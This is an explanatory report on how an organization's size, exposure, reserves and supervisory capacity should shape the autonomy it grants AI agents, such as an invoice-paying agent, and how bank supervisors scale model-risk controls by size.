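# How an organization's size should affect the autonomy it grants AI agents

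## What does an organization decide when it grants an AI agent autonomy?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A chatbot can draft an email, but an agent can also send it, read the reply and update the customer's record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the process as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Nobody writes out the full sequence beforehand, because each step depends on the result of the last. The organization that uses an agent is its deployer, and is often a different company from the model's developer or the agent's vendor.

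An agent that pays supplier invoices, for example, might read each invoice as it arrives by email, check it against a purchase order and a delivery record, then draft and send a bank transfer. The organization must first decide which mailbox and bank account the agent can use, how large a transfer it can make, and whether a staff member checks the transfer before it is sent. The technical barrier to deploying agents is low, as Reid and colleagues observe, so a three-person business can face much the same choices as a multinational.

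### Capability, permission and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can technically do. Permissions are the systems, data sources and actions the deployer has given the agent access to. Autonomy is how far the agent may act without a person approving or watching each action. People often confuse the three because they assume that a more capable agent is also more autonomous.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue against that assumption. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and they contrast two agents. One has only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, so it has high autonomy even though it can do very little. The other has many tools but low autonomy, because it regularly stops to ask its user for feedback. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's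 Infocomm Media Development Authority, similarly distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The invoice agent could have permission to send transfers and still need a clerk's approval for each one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows for this case, in which an agent may take part in an action but may not complete it independently.

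Organizations already separate ability from permission for their employees. An experienced accountant may be able to pay a large invoice and still need a manager's signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) uses this parallel to justify a two-step procedure. The organization first assesses what the agent can do, which sets an upper bound, and then chooses a level of autonomy at or below that bound. The choice depends on the possible impact of the agent's actions, whether the organization can reverse them, and who will answer for them.

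Usage data suggest that the autonomy people grant an agent can differ from what it can handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Running time is a rough measure of autonomy, since users may also have been setting harder tasks, and the data cover one product used mostly for programming.

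Feng and colleagues address the developers who design agents, but deployers and their staff also decide how much autonomy an agent has when they change its settings. For example, Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%.

### Five levels of autonomy

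Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user, the person or other agent who makes the request. The model, tools and request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes. The invoice agent can be described at each level in the same way.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*. An accounts clerk plans the day's payments and asks the agent to do parts of the work, such as reading the amount off a scanned invoice. The agent may suggest a transfer, but sends one only after the clerk approves it. At level 2 the clerk is a *collaborator* and divides the invoices with the agent, which might match the routine ones while the clerk sorts out a disputed delivery. They share a record of progress, and the clerk can rewrite the agent's work or take it over at any point.

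At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans the payment run and does most of it, but asks the clerk for knowledge it lacks, such as which suppliers to pay first when cash is short. The clerk can pause the run and request changes but may not be able to take over directly. At level 4 the user is an *approver*. The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached an action that requires sign-off, such as a transfer above $10,000 or one to an unfamiliar bank account. At level 5 the user is an *observer*. The agent pays every invoice and works around obstacles without help. The clerk can read the activity log, but the clerk's only control is an emergency switch that stops everything.

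A small change can move an agent from one level to the next. In the payments example from IMDA's version of the scale, an agent that needs approval before every payment is at the level where agent and human collaborate, and an agent that needs approval only above a set amount is one level higher. A finance director who raises the approval threshold from zero to $10,000 has given the agent more autonomy without buying a better model or adding a permission. If most invoices are for less than $10,000, most payments now go out without anyone checking them first.

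An agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different actions. The same invoice agent could match documents at level 5, pay known suppliers at level 4 and leave changes to bank details to the clerk. Frameworks such as *AI-GRACE* (2026) therefore define limits for each action.

### Approval, monitoring and reversal

Two forms of supervision recur across these levels. Under prior approval, often called human in the loop, the agent waits until a person authorizes the action. Under live monitoring, often called human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. Security Boulevard's *Flight Simulators for AI Agents Practicing the Human in the Loop* (2025) recommends prior approval for financial disbursements and legal agreements, and monitoring where speed matters and mistakes are reversible. Its definition of monitoring lets the person intervene after the fact.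 That may be too late for a bank transfer, so it matters whether the person watching can stop a payment or only learns of it afterward.

Prior approval takes staff time on every action, and it works only if the approver checks each one. Agents can act faster than people can meaningfully review, which Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor for deployments. A clerk who approves 300 payments in ten minutes spends an average of two seconds on each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that when approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy indicates. The evidence it proposes collecting includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch deliberately faulty ones, which the tester blocks before they cause harm. Two companies with the same written rules may therefore grant quite different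 amounts of autonomy. The scope of an approval also matters, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, records whether a user's consent covers one action or all those that follow.

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. In Anthropic's data, users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%, even though they auto-approved actions more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching them. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether users interrupted before any damage was done.

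A person can also approve limits on what an agent can do instead of approving each action. IMDA describes how the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent can use and the maximum total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits.

How much supervision an action needs depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. Reversibility is a property of the action and its consequences, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it does not depend on who authorized the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the person or organization behind the agent has the authority to restore it without anyone else's intervention, and no outside party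 has seen, received or acted on the change.

An error in the deployer's own ledger can meet all three conditions. A completed transfer to the wrong supplier usually fails two of them, because the money has reached an outsider and getting it back requires that outsider or a bank to act. Reid and colleagues note that once an action crosses an organizational boundary, the organization that took it cannot reverse it alone, and any remedy takes as long as the people or legal processes involved. A refund may compensate for the error, but it does not undo the harm to the right supplier if that supplier missed a bill of its own while waiting to be paid.

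*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes actions that are reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible, and holds that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. If the bank holds a transfer for two hours, the transfer is pausable in that time, so a deployer could let the agent schedule it and have a clerk check the queue. Dayos, a Singapore automation company described in IMDA's guidance, applies similar reasoning to its internal IT requests. Its agent resolves about 60% of them without an engineer, all low-severity and fully reversible, such as password resets. Another 30% require an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

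AI agents appear to take few irreversible actions, though many of the tools available to them seem to allow such actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools and put 115 of them, about a fifth, in the least recoverable class. Nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, and code is comparatively easy to restore. An agent that pays invoices would presumably have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

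### What an organization's size measures

IMDA's list of factors that affect an agent's risk does not include the organization's size. The list, which IMDA describes as non-exhaustive, includes tolerance for error, access to sensitive data and outside systems, reversibility, autonomy and task complexity. In the same guidance's case studies, IMDA describes the drug maker MSD by its 75,000 employees, the bank OCBC by its rank in assets and the software company Stability Solutions by its 26 agents. All three are reasonable descriptions of size, but they can rank organizations differently. The invented figures below show how far the rankings can diverge.

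| Measure | Payments firm | Retailer | Property company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Annual revenue | $4 million | $250 million | $60 million |
| Assets | $6 million | $120 million | $900 million |
| Customers | 2,000 | 400,000 | 150 |
| Agent actions per day | 40,000 | 600 | 30 |
| Payments sent per year | $3 billion | $180 million | $20 million |

The retailer has the most staff, revenue and customers, and the property company has the most assets. But the ten-person payments firm sends almost 17 times as much money as the retailer, averaging $12 million a day over 250 working days compared with $720,000. An agent that misdirects payments for a day before anyone notices could therefore misdirect far more money at the payments firm. Lawmakers who set duties by size have to pick one of these measures, and their choice determines which of the three firms the law treats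 as small.

People who argue that a small organization can be more relaxed, or should be more careful, are usually thinking of one of four things other than size. The first is *exposure*, the loss the deployer would itself bear if the agent failed. For the invoice agent, a rough ceiling is the largest transfer it may send without approval, multiplied by the number it can send before someone notices a fault. If the limit is $10,000 and the agent can send 40 transfers before the evening check, the ceiling is $400,000, whether the deployer has five employees or five thousand. A small firm can have less exposure than a large one if it sets a low limit, or more if it gives the agent access to its whole account.

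*Loss-absorbing capacity* is the money, insurance and backups that let an organization survive a loss and repair the damage. A $400,000 loss would put a company with $300,000 in reserves and no insurance out of business, while a company with $50 million in reserves would barely have to change its plans. Larger organizations tend to have more of this capacity, although a large and heavily indebted one may have little.

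The *ability to supervise* depends on staff time and expertise. Organizations have long divided duties so that no one person can both initiate and approve a consequential action, and Reid and colleagues recommend extending this practice to agents. A business with one bookkeeper will struggle to do this because the person who configures the agent also approves its payments. But that bookkeeper may know every supplier and quickly spot a strange invoice, while a large company's agents may produce more requests than its review team can read.

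*Spillover* is loss that falls on people or organizations other than the deployer. If the payments firm's agent sends a client's payroll to the wrong accounts, the client's employees go unpaid. Who bears that loss in the end depends partly on the firm's reserves. The firm takes on much of the loss if it can reimburse everyone, but if it goes bankrupt first, the loss stays with the client and the employees. A firm with few staff and little capital can therefore cause more spillover than a much bigger one.

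Two questions remain about how much autonomy to grant. Can an organization with less to lose reasonably let its agents do more? And do small deployers that allow a great deal endanger others? Reid and colleagues suggest that startups may be the first to find uses for highly autonomous agents because they tolerate more risk, although most of the AI-agent startups they know of supply tightly restricted ones. A startup's willingness to risk its own money is a reason to let its owners choose the limits, but it doesn't mean that the customers and suppliers whose money its agents can also reach have consented to the risk.

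## Does a larger organization have reason to allow its agents less?

Large organizations usually have more to gain from AI agents as well as more to lose, since an agent that takes a thousand times as many actions also does a thousand times as much work. The larger potential losses are a common argument for stricter limits, but size is a reason for caution only if some cost grows faster than the benefits. A short calculation shows where that can happen.

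### A calculation with three choices

Suppose an agent could take a certain type of action *n* times a year, and each action is worth *v* to the deployer. Each action has a probability *p* of being an error, and an error costs the deployer *L*. A person can review each action beforehand at a cost of *c*, and catches a share *q* of the errors. The review system also costs *F* a year regardless of the number of actions, because someone has to write the rules, set up the approval queue and train the reviewers.

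The deployer can let the agent act unreviewed, require review, or withhold the action altogether. The average gain per action is:

- unreviewed: *v* − *pL*
- reviewed: *v* − *c* − *F*/*n* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L*
- withheld: 0

Two hypothetical firms differ only in how many actions their agents take. At each firm, an action is worth $5, the agent errs once in 10,000 actions, an error costs $100,000, and a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. The review system costs each firm another $50,000 a year.

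| Choice | 5 million actions a year | 5,000 actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Act unreviewed | −$5.00 | −$5.00 |
| Act after review | +$0.99 | −$9.00 |
| Withhold the action | $0 | $0 |

Suppose an action earns $5 but, without review, causes an average loss of $10. Review costs $2 per action and cuts the average loss to $2, which leaves $1 per action to pay for the review system. That system costs the large firm one cent per action and the small firm $10, so the large firm should allow the action with review, for a gain of about $4.95 million a year, and the small firm should withhold it. In this example, the larger organization has reason to allow its agents more.

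Volume affects this result only because it spreads the fixed cost of the review system. With these figures, the system breaks even at 50,000 reviewed actions a year. If it cost nothing, both firms would gain $1 per reviewed action, and a thousandfold increase in actions would multiply the gains and losses by a thousand without changing the best choice.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls the core of this calculation the standard cost-loss model and cites work going back to 1977. In that model, a check is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of the check divided by the loss it prevents. That ratio is 1 in 50,000 here. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version that allows for errors the reviewer misses. With the fixed cost added, review is worthwhile only if *pqL* is greater than *c*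 + *F*/*n*. Review prevents $8 of expected loss per action at both firms, but it costs the large firm $2.01 per action and the small firm $12.

If the action is worth $12 instead of $5, the larger organization does have reason to grant less autonomy. An unreviewed action then gains $2 on average. The small firm would lose $2 per action with review, so it should let the agent act alone. The large firm gains $7.99 per action with review, so it should require review. The fixed cost makes review too expensive for the small firm, so it has to choose between full autonomy and none. Full autonomy is better if the action is worth more than its expected loss.

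Deployers can also review only some actions. In the simplest model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this is never the cheapest option. The deployer should review everything if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. Partial review can become the cheapest option when errors in unreviewed actions affect later ones. If the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the cheapest option leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. If it is 80% of the review cost, the cheapest option leaves only 8% unreviewed. The model is conceptual and these percentages depend on its assumptions, but it shows that when errors spread, review can be justified even if the harm from each action is less than the cost of reviewing it.

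### The fixed cost of supervision

The small firm's result depends heavily on the $50,000. An owner who reviews 20 payments a day on a phone needs no approval queue or training program. If the whole arrangement costs less than $5,000 a year, review becomes the small firm's best choice too. So it matters how much of the cost of supervision is fixed.

Regulatory compliance is a rough comparison because it also requires written procedures and specialist staff. Crain and Crain (2010), in *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms*, estimated that US federal regulation cost $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 staff and $7,755 in firms with 500 or more. The gap was widest for environmental rules, which cost the smaller firms $4,101 per employee and the larger firms $883. Economic regulations, they estimated, cost large firms more per employee than small ones.

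Later research found a different pattern. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated the share of wages that US firms spent on compliance work between 2002 and 2014. The share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. For midsize firms it was about 47% greater than for the smallest firms and 18% greater than for the largest. The economists attribute the fall among large firms to fixed costs, since a large firm can give the work to a few specialists. Small firms spend a smaller share largely because many rules exempt them.

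That second explanation does not apply to agents. A legislature can exempt a ten-person company from a reporting duty, but the company still has to set up a review process if it wants its agent's payments checked. The pattern among large firms does apply, and it supports the idea that supervision costs less per action as the number of actions grows.

A small firm can also rent supervision from a vendor that spreads the fixed cost over all its customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that approves or blocks each of the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic made it the default on most paid plans in August 2026 and stopped charging those customers for the extra computation. For a firm that uses the agent to write software, the fixed cost of this review is now close to zero. A payments agent is harder to check this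 way, because someone at the firm has to provide information about which suppliers are genuine and what the firm normally pays them.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The example assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors. The large firm needs them to catch about 70% to break even, and the evidence suggests that people who check agents at high volume can catch far fewer.

Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the large firm's reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, the firm would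 lose $5.65 on each reviewed action, which is worse than having no review.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something went wrong, so a clerk who pays the company's real suppliers may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automated check works. But other experiments have found similar weaknesses. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which participants missed small but consequential errors in an agent's work. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because their generic checks could not reveal them.

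One reason may be that errors are rare. In visual search experiments, people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. In the original experiment, as recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), cites increases from 10% to between 30% and 40%, and notes similar patterns among radiologists and airport screeners. Reading a payment request is a different task from searching an image, but a 30% miss rate would be enough to eliminate the large firm's gain, and its agent's errors are a hundred times rarer than the targets in the original experiment.

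Reviewer fatigue depends on how many actions each person checks, which doesn't necessarily increase with the size of the firm. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, $2 pays for two minutes of review. The large firm would need about 98 full-time reviewers, each checking around 200 actions a day and encountering about five errors a year. At the small firm, one person would spend 40 minutes a day checking 20 actions and encounter an error every two years. The small firm's reviewer is less likely to be tired, but has just as little reason to expect an error in the next payment.

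Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the limit at the point where the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs equals the reviewers' available time. Beyond that point, reviewers skip items or check them less thoroughly, and undetected errors rise with volume. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. That projection is meant for institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how much others submit, whereas a company can cap the number of actions its own agents take.

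Sending more actions to a tired reviewer can even let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each one. When all 125 actions in the test went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the system sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% did. Turan acknowledges that this effect follows from the assumption about fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers of agents. But Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, so the assumption is at least reasonable.

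The cost of each review can also rise with volume. *Queue & AI* (2026) models review as a queue in which every extra minute spent on one AI draft delays other tasks, so a busy reviewer's time costs more than the hourly wage. Small differences in the agent's accuracy then matter a great deal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. Humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

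Large organizations have more ways to keep reviewers alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, dividing long periods of oversight into shifts and planting known errors as a test. A business with one bookkeeper can plant errors but has nobody to rotate with. Automated checks may help both firms more than these measures do. If a check caught 89% of payment errors at negligible cost, each action would be worth about $3.90 more at either firm, before subtracting the cost of good payments it wrongly blocked. Nobody has shown that a check can do this for payments, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

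### The case for stricter limits in large organizations

The simplest argument for allowing less is that an error costs a large organization more. If each error cost the large firm $1 million instead of $100,000, even reviewed actions would lose $17 on average, and the firm should not allow them. Insurance data partly support the premise. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and defines large companies as those with at least $2 billion in revenue. Of these companies' claims, 24% cost at least $5 million, compared with 0.7% for smaller companies. Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs* implies that a large company's average claim cost about 51 times as much as a smaller company's. But the large companies' average revenue was 116 times as high, so the loss was smaller in proportion to revenue.

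These claims are mostly about attacks such as ransomware, which can stop a whole company from operating. The cost of a mistaken payment depends on the agent's payment limit, not on the company's revenue.

A stronger argument is that an agent may repeat one fault across many accounts before anyone notices. The calculation gives the average loss, which is a good guide only when errors are independent. If the large firm's agent acted without review and its errors were independent, it would make about 500 a year, give or take a few dozen. The firm would lose close to $50 million every year and could budget for it.

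Now suppose that all of a day's actions are right or wrong together, perhaps because they rely on the same supplier list, which may be outdated. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models shared errors by giving all agents a single error draw with some probability and independent draws otherwise, which leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. If every day had a shared draw, the large firm would have no errors in about 97.5% of years. In the remaining 2.5%, all 20,000 of a day's actions would go wrong, at a cost of $2 billion. The average annual loss is still $50 million, but a reserve of that size would cover only a fortieth of the loss when the fault occurred.

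The small firm faces the same 2.5% chance of losing a whole day's actions, which would be 20 actions and $2 million. The two are equally exposed in proportion to volume. Correlated errors therefore remove the advantage a large organization would have if its many errors were independent and averaged out, but they are not by themselves a reason for it to have stricter limits than a small one.

Review can help with a repeated fault, because a reviewer who has an 80% chance of spotting each bad payment will almost certainly spot one of the first few. That assumes each miss is independent of the others. If reviewers all check payments against the same outdated supplier list, they will all approve the same bad payments. Adding reviewers who use the same list would not help, but a separate source of information could.

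Large organizations may also find such faults harder to eliminate. Curti, Frame and Mihov (2020), in *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, studied 299,673 operational losses at 38 large US banking companies between 2001 and 2016. Operational losses come from failures of processes, people or systems, or from outside events. A company with 1% more assets had 1.2% more losses, so one twice as large would be expected to lose about 2.3 times as much. The largest companies also had more extreme losses, and their past problems tended to persist, whereas past losses at the smaller companies in the sample were generally followed by fewer losses.

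The three economists had reasons to expect either result. Large banks can afford better technology and risk management, they face closer supervision, and their many business lines limit the damage from any one failure. But complexity makes it harder for managers to see what is happening, and banks that expect a government rescue may take more risks. The second set of effects was stronger in these data. Failures in duties to clients, faulty products and improper business practices accounted for most of the relationship with size, which fits the concern about legal exposure. The paper's example is Wells Fargo, which opened millions of accounts without customers' authorization. The bank paid billions of dollars in penalties and settlements, and its supervisor barred it from growing.

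The case didn't involve an AI agent, but it shows that one bad practice, repeated across many customers, can cost more than the sum of the individual errors. The study is less useful for comparing large organizations with small ones, because even the smallest bank in it had $50 billion in assets. The evidence supports extra caution at very large, complex institutions, but it doesn't show that a company with 1,000 staff is riskier than one with ten.

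### The case for stricter limits in small organizations

A small firm may not survive its first serious error. If an action is worth $12, an unreviewed one gains $2 on average after the expected cost of errors. Over 5,000 actions a year, the small firm expects to gain $10,000, but it also has a 39% chance of at least one error, and each error costs $100,000. If the firm has $80,000 in reserves and its owner takes out the profits every year, a single error will close it. The chance of this within five years is about 92%.

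The expected gain is correct as an average over thousands of such firms, where the profits of those that avoid an error outweigh the losses of the rest. But a single firm that closes after an error cannot draw on the other firms' profits or earn the money back later. Its owner loses the reserves and everything the business would have earned afterward. If those future earnings are $400,000, the owner's expected loss is $48 per action, and the action is no longer worth allowing for $12. Other people bear the $20,000 that the firm cannot pay.

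It is hard to establish how likely an incident is to cost that much, because estimates vary enormously. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2025), 62.5% of US small businesses that had suffered a breach put the total impact above $250,000. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the UK's technology department, found a median cost of zero for businesses' most disruptive breach or attack. Among businesses with fewer than 50 staff, even the 95th percentile was only £4,000. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), which draws on publicly reported incidents, gives a median loss of almost $3 million.

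Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each source counts. The UK survey includes every phishing email that a business identified as an attack, while incidents that reach the public record tend to be serious. DSIT also warns that rare, very expensive incidents are difficult to measure in a survey of this size. None of these figures is a good estimate of *L* for a payments agent, and a small firm would do better to calculate its own exposure.

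The firm also has to know how often its agent errs, which is hard to estimate at low volume. Lonkar gives a standard approximation called the rule of three: after *n* independent trials with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A year of 5,000 actions without an error shows only that the rate is probably below 6 in 10,000. At that rate the expected loss would be $60 per action, far more than the $5 the action is worth.

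To justify unreviewed actions worth $5 each, a firm would have to show an error rate below 1 in 20,000, which takes 60,000 actions without an error. The large firm performs that many in three working days, and the small firm in 12 years. Lonkar recommends a new assessment whenever the model, its instructions or the surrounding software changes, so the small firm would have to start again long before it finished. Correlated errors make this harder for both firms, because 20,000 actions that succeed or fail together provide little more information than one. A vendor could pool records from many small customers if they use the agent in similar ways.

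Small organizations are also less prepared to respond to incidents. DSIT found that 21% of micro businesses (those with fewer than ten staff) had a formal incident response plan, compared with 57% of medium and 76% of large businesses. It is less clear that small organizations have weak backups, since 74% of all UK businesses, most of which are very small, back up data securely to a cloud service. However, a backup would not recover a misdirected payment.

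Insurance can replace the risk of a ruinous loss with a regular premium. In the UK survey, 55% of small businesses had some insurance against cyber risks, compared with 47% of all businesses. However, a policy written for cyberattacks may not cover a payment that the firm's own agent made by mistake. According to *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006), correlated failures within one firm affect its decision to seek insurance, while failures that strike many firms at once affect the premium an insurer sets.

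However, preparedness does not always improve with size. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, compared firms' cybersecurity preparedness scores with their revenue. In most sectors, and especially in finance, midsize firms tended to score worse than both smaller and larger ones. A rule that loosened limits steadily as firms grew would therefore give midsize firms more freedom than small firms, even though the midsize firms tended to be less prepared.

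### Whether a shortage of staff justifies more autonomy

Defenders of looser limits can reply that small firms stand to gain the most from agents because they have so few people. The calculation includes this benefit in the value of each action. If an agent at a large company chases late payments, it may save only the wages of a clerk who would otherwise chase them. At a three-person company where nobody has time for the task, the agent may bring in money the company would never have collected. That could make each action worth $12 instead of $5, and at $12 the small firm's average gain is higher without review.

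Requiring approval for everything could also cancel the benefit. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI*, which summarizes a survey of more than 2,000 respondents, makes this point about excessive supervision in general. Anthropic reports that business users who switched to automated checks submitted about 25% more code changes, although they may have been more productive to begin with. In a small firm the reviewer is often the owner, whose time is worth more than a clerk's, so *c* may be higher than $2 as well.

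The reply gives a good reason to use agents, but it doesn't address the risk of ruin. A shortage of staff makes each action more valuable, but it doesn't make an error less likely to close the business, and it leaves fewer people to notice and repair one. The small firm has more control over the size of the loss. If it limits the agent to payments that could lose at most $10,000 each and leaves larger ones to the owner, the expected loss falls to $1 per action, and an unreviewed action worth $5 gains $4 on average. With the same limit, unreviewed actions are also the best choice for the large firm, at $4 against $2.79 with review.

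A limit on each payment is not enough if errors are correlated. A fault that affected all 20 of the small firm's payments in one day could cost $200,000, more than twice its reserves. If the firm also capped the day's total at $40,000 and checked the account every evening, it could survive a day on which every payment went wrong.

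## How do bank supervisors adjust model and agent controls to a bank's size?

A company that lets an agent send payments usually answers only to its own managers and auditors for the limits it sets. A bank also answers to examiners, the government staff who inspect its finances and controls. Examiners have long had to decide how much to require of banks of very different sizes. Most of their experience is with quantitative models, such as formulas that estimate whether a borrower will repay. Testing, approving, monitoring and limiting these models is called model risk management.

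Banking is the most developed precedent for limits on agents because banks have used models to make decisions about other people's money for decades, and supervisors have written guidance on how to check those models. A faulty credit model can repeat one error across thousands of applicants, much as a payments agent can when its supplier list is outdated. But a credit model only produces an estimate that a person or another system uses to make a decision, while an agent can carry out the decision itself.

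### The 2011 guidance and the cost of validation

US supervisors set out the main ideas in SR 11-7, joint guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. They said model risk arises when a model is wrong or when people use a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit. They advised banks to validate each model by examining the theory and data behind it, monitoring it in use and comparing its estimates with what later happened. More material models called for more thorough validation, so a model that priced a bank's main loan product deserved closer checks than one that forecast demand for office supplies.

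The guidance also relied on "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of those who built it and have enough influence to get it changed. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, one of the world's largest banks, lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives while a faulty new model understated the risk of the trades. The bank's own inquiry found that the model ran on spreadsheets and that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The bank had plenty of specialists, but its reviewers approved the model without challenging it effectively.

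SR 11-7 had no asset threshold. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, added one when it adopted the guidance in 2017. It did not expect the guidance to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

The 2011 guidance recommended reviewing each model at least once a year. A review could conclude that the last validation was still good enough, but a cautious small bank could easily mistake the recommendation for a call for annual validation. In 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks, which mainly take deposits and lend locally, need not validate their models every year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance, cites that statement.

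Suppose an outside firm charges $40,000 to validate a model. A bank with $300 million in assets and a 1% return on them earns $3 million a year, so validating six models annually would take 8% of its profit. A $60 billion bank with the same return and 300 models would spend 2%. If the small bank validated each model every three years instead, its average annual cost would fall below 3% of profit, but a fault could go unnoticed for longer, and the bank's small size would not reduce the harm to a borrower whom the model wrongly rejected.

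### The $30 billion line

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller organizations with significant exposure to model risk, either because their models are prevalent and complex or because they do things that community banks traditionally don't.

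A hypothetical bank with $40 billion in assets makes ordinary mortgages and relies on a few well-understood models. Another, with $8 billion, lends online across the country and uses hundreds of models to choose customers and set interest rates. If assets were the only test, the guidance would be aimed at the first bank, even though the second needs it more. The exception brings in the online lender, but someone has to examine its models to know that the exception applies.

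The bulletin does not explain the choice of $30 billion, although the OCC had used the same figure in 2025 to define community banks. The threshold is 30 times the FDIC's earlier one, and only a small fraction of US banks are that large. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk at institutions of all sizes.

The agencies expect their guidance to be more useful to banks above $30 billion, but no legal duty begins at that size. The OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. A $40 billion bank can therefore depart from the guidance, and a $20 billion bank can choose to follow it.

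The size threshold has no direct effect on agents, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. If a bank uses a statistical model to score payments for fraud and an agent to act on the scores, the guidance covers the model but not the agent, regardless of the bank's size.

The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without applying statistical, economic or financial theories. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies such theories to produce estimates. A program that pays every invoice with a matching purchase order would not count as a model, however much money it sent.

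### How the OCC classifies agents

On November 4, 2026, the OCC addressed agents directly in *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. The framework covers AI in general, including agents that banks already use. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order, which uses it for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence.

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The OCC suggests that stricter controls may include tighter restrictions on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. A bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how far the bank hands decisions or actions over to the software) and the degree of human oversight. The OCC considers technical sophistication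 a poor guide to risk. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

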